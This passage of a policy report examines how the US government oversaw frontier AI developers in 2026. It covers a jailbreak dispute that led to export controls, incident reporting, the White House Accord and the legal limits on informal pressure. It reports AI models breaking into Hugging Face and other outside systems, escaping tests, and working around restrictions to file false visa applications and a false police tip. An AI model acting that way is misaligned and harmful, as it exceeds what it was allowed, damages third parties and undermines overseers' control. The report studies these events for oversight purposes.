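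Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak that exposed Mythos's cyber capabilities, and that Amodei refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarised his post as saying that the administration then issued the export control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Sacks said that the export control was unrelated to the earlier dispute with the Pentagon. He accused Anthropic of inconsistency for promoting Mythos as a cyberweapon in need of regulation and then dismissing a jailbreak as minor. The Tribune's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix* quoted him calling the government's demand a "reasonable safety request".

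The post gave a reason for the restriction and a condition for ending it, as an official statement might. But Sacks presented these as his own understanding, so Anthropic could not safely treat them as the Commerce Department's terms.

Most others on the administration's side spoke anonymously, including to Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) and to Fox Business for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a further motive that Sacks had not given.

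| Point in dispute | Sacks and others on the government's side | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It gave people access to a cyberweapon who should not have it | It was narrow, and exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model; the company brushed off the warning | The company never refused to fix anything; it received a demand to withdraw the models, without details |
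| Had the government accepted the release? | Anthropic failed to "honor" the June executive order, and the release was the order's first test | The company had told the government about the release several times; it had explicit approval, or at least no objection |
| Did suspected Chinese access matter? | Partly, according to one person familiar with the decision | The White House did not raise it in the conversations about the jailbreak |

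The published technical evidence mostly supports Anthropic on how serious the jailbreak was. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions software defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome.

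Officials still had a reasonable argument for caution. A jailbreak that produces harmless results in one test may produce dangerous results in another, and the government would want to find this out before an attack. thezvi, who thinks there was no real jailbreak, suggests settling the point by testing whether the technique lets Fable 5 exploit real, unpatched flaws that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot. Going by Moussouris's description, Amazon's report did not include such a test.

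Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak is harder to accept as stated. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Anthropic also told officials that the jailbreak was simple and did not reveal a flaw in its safeguards. An official who thought the matter urgent may well have taken this as a refusal to do anything. But Anthropic did not announce a fix until the end of June, so if officials really gave it 90 minutes, it could only have withdrawn the models in that time.

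The complaint about the executive order is weak because President Trump had signed the order on 2 June, a week before the release, and its voluntary testing framework did not yet exist. Anthropic had worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers for several weeks before the launch. But the accounts from Anthropic's side also differ. Axios reported that the company claimed explicit approval, while in an earlier Axios story a source close to the company said only that the government had not objected.

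The suspicion about China may have come from the earlier argument over the telecommunications company. The White House says it threatened export controls at the time, but a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic cut off access without any such threat. Even if the Chinese connection did not directly affect Friday's decision, the argument had probably made officials less willing to trust Anthropic's judgement about a jailbreak.

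Several officials also complained about Anthropic's manner. One told Fox Business that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Another source, familiar with the administration's thinking, told Axios that if a perfect technical fix was impossible, the answer might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy." A company cannot easily plan for such a condition, which also differs greatly from the one Sacks described.

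### How the restriction ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. Officials told Axios that the Commerce Department would meet three of them on Monday. Anthropic also had meetings scheduled with the CIA and with Kratsios, PCAST's other co-chair, to discuss how it would follow the executive order. By Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build.

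Lutnick made the first concession on Friday 26 June. He wrote in a letter that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

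The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. By Anthropic's account, CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the government's reason for needing the models offline for more than two weeks is less clear.

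Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test them before a broad release;
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research on AI security;
- work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

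Anthropic was already doing some of this work with the government, but described part of it as new. In his letter, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments as the reason for lifting the controls, including one to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to DW. The final terms therefore went well beyond the repair Sacks had described. Customers who relied on his post would have expected the models back as soon as Anthropic blocked one technique.

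The promises also addressed the lack of a common way for developers and officials to judge how bad a jailbreak was, which had made the dispute worse. Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. A score would have given the two sides a shared measure of severity to argue from, though it would not have settled whether the model should stay online.

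In July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs Commerce's export control bureau, about the decision. He said the restriction "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

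Kessler's statement can be true even if Jassy's call started the process. But Lutnick's letter went out about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which left little time for a new evaluation. Officials may have relied on earlier work on Mythos, or on the NSA's existing concerns. Without a published assessment, it is hard to tell how much technical analysis of Fable 5 came before the letter.

Representative Ami Bera asked what authority the government had to make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they do not follow the process in the June order. Developers had probably concluded this already. One person familiar with the June events told Axios they amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". An official added that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration,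 although the executive order imposed no such requirement.

### July: the breach of Hugging Face

The White House responded much more mildly to the breach of Hugging Face, although it involved a real intrusion into another company. A White House official told Reuters that Kratsios, the president's main technology adviser, received a briefing after OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July and was monitoring the situation. It is unclear who briefed him, or whether OpenAI warned the government before it told the public. Kratsios is not known to have asked OpenAI for anything or made a recommendation, although he may have done more in private.

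Members of Congress were more active. Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, spoke to OpenAI employees about the breach and cited it to support his existing proposal for mandatory NSA testing.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also broken into outside systems, and it planned an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Representative Lori Trahan called for hearings and wrote, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system", according to CFO Dive. No agency gained new powers over either company as a result.

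Commerce did not publicly restrict the OpenAI models, although it had restricted Fable 5 six weeks earlier after a test in which nobody was hurt and no outside system was damaged. It may have held back because the intrusion was over by the time OpenAI disclosed it, because the company had come forward itself, or because the models were unreleased, so the government could not protect the public by withdrawing them. Commerce could have required a licence for OpenAI's foreign employees to work on the models, but that would have done little to stop a model from escaping a test.

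Another possible reason is that the administration trusted OpenAI more than Anthropic. In June an official had told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats, because none had reached the level of Mythos. That technical judgement is hard to separate from the administration's poor relations with Anthropic. Still, one of OpenAI's models had gone through government reviews before late June, and the company said such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios.

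The Hugging Face breach also exposed a gap in the testing framework that agencies were preparing under the June order. In September, *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) cited sources who said the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models caused before release. The breach was such an incident. The White House planned to keep the framework secret, and the few companies it had consulted were relying largely on memory of its contents, so outsiders would have struggled to check whether OpenAI had followed it.

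The FTC's October subpoenas may reach the July events, but they came almost three months after OpenAI's disclosure.

### October: false submissions to government websites

On 9 October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. A test model had filed 20 visa applications, and another model had sent a false tip to Philadelphia police. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

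In July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip ended up marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the part of the delay that came after Anthropic found the tip.

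The Super Intelligence Force responded the same day with a statement, which Axios printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). The task force told developers that reporting such incidents was "not optional", but it did not name a penalty for failing to report. Its four leaders added that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Developers also had to correct any rogue behaviour immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

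The legal basis for "not optional" was weak. The task force was five days old and had not yet adopted its charter. The visa applications and the police tip also closely resemble the false housing complaints in the worked example above. Neither federal nor state law required the company to report those complaints.

Although the statement set no penalty, developers had a reason to take it seriously because Ferguson, one of the four leaders behind it, also chairs the FTC. The agency's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI became public the following week. According to CBS News, the FTC had begun its investigation in the summer, before the statement, so the subpoenas were not a means of enforcing it.

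The task force's choice of case could also discourage disclosure. Anthropic had disclosed the submissions itself and received a public reprimand within hours, while OpenAI's disclosure in July had led to a briefing and some monitoring. If developers conclude that disclosure leads to a reprimand, some may define an incident more narrowly or wait longer before telling anyone. The task force could reduce that risk by treating prompt reports more leniently than late ones. In its statement, it did at least aim its criticism at delay and poor correction, and the complaint about delay was fair in the police case.

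After the statement, Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, took charge of building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, Stan reported. The government had still not stated a penalty for companies that ignored the demand. The statement's effect on reporting is hard to measure from this case because Anthropic had already reported the incidents and changed its testing before the task force could ask.

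### What PCAST did as a council

PCAST does not appear to have acted as a body in any of these cases. There is no public sign that the council met, wrote a letter or made a recommendation about Fable 5, the Hugging Face breach or the October submissions before the task force asked for help. Its co-chairs were involved, but in other capacities. Kratsios had a meeting scheduled with Anthropic in June and received the July briefing as the president's science and technology adviser, a job that does not depend on the council.

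It was less clear whether Sacks spoke for himself or for PCAST. He wrote in the first person and reported his own conversations, but news outlets identified him by his PCAST title, which was his main remaining role in the administration. Readers could easily have taken his account for the council's view. There is no evidence that the other members had discussed the dispute or agreed that Anthropic was at fault.

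Because the council was made up mostly of executives and investors, it was unlikely to meet between Jassy's call on Thursday and Lutnick's letter on Friday. It had more time during the 18 days of the restriction, when an independent opinion on the jailbreak might have helped both sides. It could have formed a technical group to examine Amazon's report if the president or a co-chair had asked. The council received no task until October, when the Super Intelligence Force agreed to commission a general study of AI risk from it. The task force did not ask it to investigate any of the three incidents.

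### The three cases compared

| | June: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | July: Hugging Face | October: visa applications and police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of response | Export controls about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent; lifted after 18 days | White House monitoring after the disclosure on 21 July; a bill in Congress two days later | Public statement on the day of Anthropic's disclosure |
| Main actors | Lutnick imposed the controls; Sacks explained them publicly; CAISI tested the safeguards | Kratsios monitored; members of Congress proposed new powers | The four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force |
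| Instrument | Licence requirement backed by civil and criminal penalties | No formal power at the time; FTC subpoenas in October sought records on safety incidents | Demand for reports with no stated penalty; FTC subpoenas became public the following week, in an investigation already under way |
| What the company did | Withdrew both models, added a safeguard and promised the government early access to some future models | Disclosed the breach | Disclosed the submissions and suspended live internet access for internal evaluations |
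| Result for oversight | Developers learned that Commerce could restrict a model by letter | Several proposals, but no new law by early December | Work began on a system for early warnings to the government |
| PCAST as a body | No known action | No known action | Received a request for a general study of AI risk |

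## How advisers and companies communicate

The government learned of the three incidents of 2026 in quite different ways because federal advisers and developers have no single procedure for reporting problems or making requests. They use several channels, most of them informal, and outsiders can check the communications in only a few of them.

| Channel | Who usually starts it | What passes | Public record | What the company gets |
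|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefings and meetings | Either side | Policy plans, warnings, requests to delay or limit a release | Usually none, apart from press reports | Early notice and a chance to change the plan |
| Testing agreements | The evaluator and the developer together | Access to models in one direction, test findings in the other | The existence of the agreement; findings only if the evaluator publishes them | Expert feedback and a government test to cite |
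| Seats on PCAST | The president, who appoints members | Knowledge of the industry; advice to the president | FACA's general rules on open meetings and records | Influence on the advice, and early sight of the government's questions |
| Open letters and company statements | Companies or their staff | Warnings and policy proposals | The full text | Public credit and influence over the debate |
| Official posts and readouts | The White House | Announcements, demands, agreed dates | Whatever officials choose to release | Notice of what officials expect, and public praise or blame |

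### Private briefings and meetings

Officials often use private briefings to try out a policy. In spring 2026 the White House briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The companies cooperated partly because they hoped to avoid harsher measures. Talking early also let them object while officials could still change the plan, and in the order he signed in June, Trump asked for much less advance access than was proposed in an earlier draft.

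Officials also make requests in private that they might struggle to impose by law. That spring the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, gives two apparent reasons. Officials feared that the model's hacking ability would reach the wrong people, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The second reason concerns the government's own service as a customer and has little to do with public safety. A formal order would normally have needed a legal basis, which would have made the two reasons easier to separate. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

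In June the White House told OpenAI not to release its GPT-5.6 model to the public yet. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview period. Altman hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. There was no published order, and the public learned of the arrangement through press reports about the memo.

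The talks of 15 September left even less of a record. The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* relied on people familiar with the matter. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer and its main representative in Washington, spoke remotely with Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about AI safety risks. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for regulation and slower development of the most advanced systems. Trump had responded by dismissing fears about AI as a hoax.

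Anthropic declined to comment on the talks. A defence official said that the department keeps in contact with frontier developers and that its stance on Anthropic had not changed. Neither side has revealed what it asked for or whether the other agreed.

The privacy of the call was probably useful to both sides. Michael had helped lead the failed negotiations before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over the blacklisting. In a public hearing, they would most likely have repeated their positions from the lawsuit. Lutnick, by contrast, had said earlier that month that Anthropic had "gotten religion" and repaired its relationship with the government. For a company that two departments view differently, a private call with both may be the quickest way to learn its standing with the government.

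### Testing agreements

Testing agreements are more formal, though still voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024 with CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* describes memorandums of understanding that gave the institute access to new models before and after public release. In return, the institute would advise the companies on making the models safer. The Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in spring 2026.

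The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. A developer that gives one government access to a model may therefore also be providing information to another. Later that year the two institutes published joint reports on their tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1, so outsiders could see what the testers had tried and found.

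The American institute, CAISI, has since become much less open. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in autumn 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. CAISI has no permanent director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's.

Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but more influence inside the government would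 not help outsiders judge a model if the findings stayed unpublished.

Secrecy also changes what a company gains from a test. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it said publicly that CAISI's researchers considered its safeguards extremely strong. CAISI does not appear to have published its own account, so readers had to rely on Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a good result.

### Executives on the advisory council

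A seat on PCAST gives a company a more regular connection to the White House. Three of the six companies that signed the White House Accord had a prominent figure among the council's first members, although Jensen Huang has since resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. OpenAI and Anthropic had nobody among the first members.

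This difference became more important in October, when the Super Intelligence Force commissioned the council's study of AI risk. David Sacks will lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. It will cover the control of models, and the best-known failures of control in 2026 involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their competitors on the council can help frame the study's questions, which is one of the conflicts of interest that critics raise. OpenAI and Anthropic have to wait to be consulted, though the task force plans to engage with developers, consumer groups, civil liberties advocates and the police, according to NDTV.

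FACA's rules cover the council's formal meetings and papers, but they generally do not cover a phone call between one member and an official. An executive may have the most influence in such calls.

### Letters, posts and readouts

Companies write open letters to reach people beyond the officials they already talk to. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described an earlier letter that called for controls on the pace of AI development.

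Anyone can read such a letter and later compare it with what the signatories did, which is an advantage over a private briefing. The letter is also a form of lobbying. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that analysts and former government evaluators thought the two companies were using their public warnings to win favour and set the terms of their own safety rules. The warnings could be correct even if the companies had those motives.

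The White House communicates publicly through social media posts and readouts, short official summaries of meetings. Trump's post announcing the Super Intelligence Force surprised much of the industry. Four people from technology companies told Politico that the White House had not widely informed companies beforehand, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*. The White House gave Semafor its account of the task force's first meeting before other outlets, as Gold noted.

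Readouts are the main public evidence of what the task force does. They record decisions and who is responsible for each task, but rarely who disagreed or what a company refused to do.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page public document, but most of the information it requires would stay inside the companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's xAI signed it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers of controls and audits, which had no dates at first. CNA reported that members of the task force and the companies agreed on dates on 3 December.

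| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
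| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Each company is to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, and the board committee may hold its first review on the day they are due. The first round of audits and reviews can therefore show that a company has set up the right teams, but little about how well its controls work.

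The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Until they agree on common standards, an auditor could pass a company that meets its own weak standards and fail a competitor that falls short of stricter ones. Shorouk News reports that Jay Clayton, the task force's chair, is working with the signatories on shared standards and has suggested that more companies could join. Microsoft and Amazon are among the large companies that have not signed.

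Clayton has pointed to risk management under the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as a model, according to Hindustan Times. The Accord's layers resemble those in a bank, where an internal audit team and a board committee check the people who take the risks. But the Federal Reserve can also send examiners into a bank it supervises, and they can read the internal audits. Under the Accord, the auditors report to the company's own board, and the quoted text does not require the company to send those reports to the government or publish them.

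In return for these promises, the companies may avoid stricter rules for now. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", and the Accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, but the FTC could treat a false claim of compliance as deceptive.

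The Accord is more specific than the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from seven companies in 2023. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of those commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Accord sets dates for the companies and assigns each task to a named layer of responsibility. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, but probably not what the auditor finds.

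### The reporting protocol

Michael's early-warning system is meant to give the government "systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. He also leads a committee on reporting and response. Scott Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson leads a third on law enforcement and responsibility.

On 16 October, the day after the task force's first meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on part of the problem: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, CAISI's parent body), the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the guidance's main term, "control incident", as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and, in doing so, compromises the limits its operator set. An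 event counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, but not if an attacker caused the behaviour, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent read.

A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The guidance provides channels for sharing information with the three agencies about both control incidents and near-misses. Under the guidance, developers should also preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

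This definition is much broader than those in the state laws. The 30 false housing complaints in the earlier worked example would probably count as a control incident, although neither California nor New York would require a report. But the guidance is voluntary, so the developer would have no duty to tell anyone.

Michael's own protocol has to cover more than this, because his remit includes jailbreaks and hacks by outsiders. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that on 12 November he told the task force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The White House appears not to have published a protocol by early December. The dates it announced on 3 December were for the Accord.

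Accounts differ on what legal protection a company would get for reporting. Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg, reported that task force officials had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies that suffer attacks because AI has overwhelmed their defences. CNA's account also concerns victims, in sectors such as banking and energy. Relief for victims might have helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's models attacked it in July, but it would not have helped OpenAI. It seems more likely that the relief is meant for victims, since CNA relied on a statement from the administration and Bloomberg on an anonymous official.

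In October, Michael also threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Michael is designing the reporting system, and Ferguson, who serves on the same task force, runs the FTC's investigation. A developer's lawyers would want to know whether Ferguson's committee could see a report sent to Michael's, and the administration has given no clear public answer.

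### The cryptography request

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were testing unreleased models in late 2026 when they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret on the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses privately to the government.

The NSA then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI cryptography research. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a request that only tightly defined teams, coordinating closely with the agency, do such work. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but, like the companies, thought it posed no immediate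 danger.

On 2 December, US security agencies publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards based on different mathematics. The two companies followed with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They wrote that they had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Other companies can probably learn more about the urgency from that change of plan than from the assurance that the public faces no immediate threat.

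The joint statement does not mention the NSA's request or announce a pause. It argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This looks like a refusal, but the restricted access and close consultation resemble the working arrangement the NSA reportedly wanted. The companies may have accepted limits on who does the research while rejecting a halt. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, because neither the request nor the reply is public.

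The task force took a very different approach on 9 October, when it publicly told developers that reporting incidents was "not optional". Its statement addressed every developer at once, and anyone could read it and later ask whether a company had complied. It also had to be general, whereas the NSA could privately discuss particular weaknesses with the two companies that had found them, and both sides could change position without appearing to back down. A public demand also commits the officials who make it, since people will notice if a company ignores it and officials do nothing. If a company turns down a private request, officials can drop the matter or apply more pressure, and the public may never hear about either.

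### Candour and secrecy

Supporters of confidential channels argue that companies admit more when their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Hoefer explains that a developer might hesitate to report an incident because a useful report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which is exactly what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know. Research by GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends extending reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports.

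There is little evidence so far that private contact has produced this candour. OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their models' escapes weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA. These companies already had testing agreements or regular conversations with officials. They may have told the government earlier in private, but no public record shows it.

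The argument for candour depends more on legal protection than on secrecy, and a reporting system can protect those who report while keeping little secret. Since the 1970s, pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report in time. A similar system for AI would be harder to run, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had filed a report. It could still publish the type of failure and how it was fixed.

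Secrecy can also keep information from the people an incident affects. Anthropic detected the false tip to Philadelphia police in late September and told the department in early October. If Anthropic had reported only to a confidential federal office, the police might still not know. Other developers also need to hear about failures their own models could repeat.

Technical details that would help an attacker are the most justifiable to keep secret. The cryptography case shows that officials can withhold them and still tell the public that a weakness exists and what to do about it. The decision to withhold the discovery dates is harder to justify. Publishing an approximate month would probably give an attacker little help and would let outsiders check the companies' claim that they reported promptly.

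## Informal pressure and its legal limits

American officials may criticise a company, ask it for favours and urge it to change course even if no statute authorises them to, but the Constitution bars them from using threats to suppress speech. The leading case on the difference between persuasion and coercion concerned an advisory commission that could not punish anyone.

### Advice as censorship

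In 1956 Rhode Island's legislature created the Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. Its members reviewed books and magazines and sent distributors lists of titles they considered objectionable for readers under 18. In their notices, they thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and mentioned the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity. The commission also sent its lists to local police.

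One wholesaler, which distributed Bantam's paperbacks in most of the state, received at least 35 notices. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done about them. The firm stopped taking orders for the listed titles and collected unsold copies from shops.

Four publishers sued, and in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled against the commission. Rhode Island had argued that the commission simply exhorted booksellers and advised them of their legal rights, a defence the Court called "untenable". The wholesaler could have ignored every notice without breaking the law, but the justices reasoned that people do not lightly disregard a thinly veiled threat of prosecution. The ruling left officials some room to consult a business privately to help it obey the law.

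After *Bantam Books*, officials cannot defend a request just by saying that the body behind it is advisory. But the commission in that case had more leverage than many advisory bodies, because it could recommend prosecutions and the police followed up on its notices. A council that only writes reports for the president would be harder to portray as a censor.

### The factors courts weigh

In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously applied the same principle to a regulator. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, alleged that she had used this power to make insurers cut ties with it after a 2018 school shooting. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, was then accused of violating New York law. Vullo allegedly told Lloyd's that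 she would focus enforcement on its syndicates with ties to the NRA and ignore others that wrote similar policies, according to JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024).

The case had not gone to trial, so the justices had to assume the allegations were true. On that basis, they held that the NRA had a valid claim. Vullo was free to condemn the NRA and to enforce insurance law, but she could not use enforcement to punish or suppress the group's advocacy.

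To separate coercion from persuasion, several appeals courts use four factors, which the Congressional Research Service (2024) lists:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory authority;
- whether the recipient perceived a threat;
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

An official's authority is one factor, though no single factor settles a case. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the greater and more direct that authority, the less free a person will feel to disregard a directive, according to the ABA Journal.

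Even a strong claim may bring little compensation. In July 2025, the federal appeals court in New York held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless the law was clearly established when they acted.

### Who can sue

*Murthy v. Missouri*, which the Supreme Court decided about a month after *Vullo*, makes it harder for third parties to challenge informal pressure. Two states and five social media users had sued federal officials for urging platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing (the right to bring the case), so it did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

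To get an injunction, the plaintiffs had to link the removal of their posts to particular officials and show that the same thing was likely to happen again soon. They failed partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had started doing so before much of the pressure began.

A developer that an official threatens would have little trouble showing standing to sue, but its customers might. In June 2026, for example, the White House told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. A researcher who wanted the model would have had to show that the White House caused the delay and that OpenAI would not have waited anyway. Sam Altman's memo about customer-by-customer approval would have been good evidence of this, and more direct than anything the plaintiffs in *Murthy* had. But once OpenAI released the model, the researcher would also have had to show that another delay like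 it was likely.

The developer is therefore usually best placed to sue, but it also has the most to lose, because it may need export licences, government contracts and goodwill from the same officials.

### Persuasion, warning, threat and retaliation

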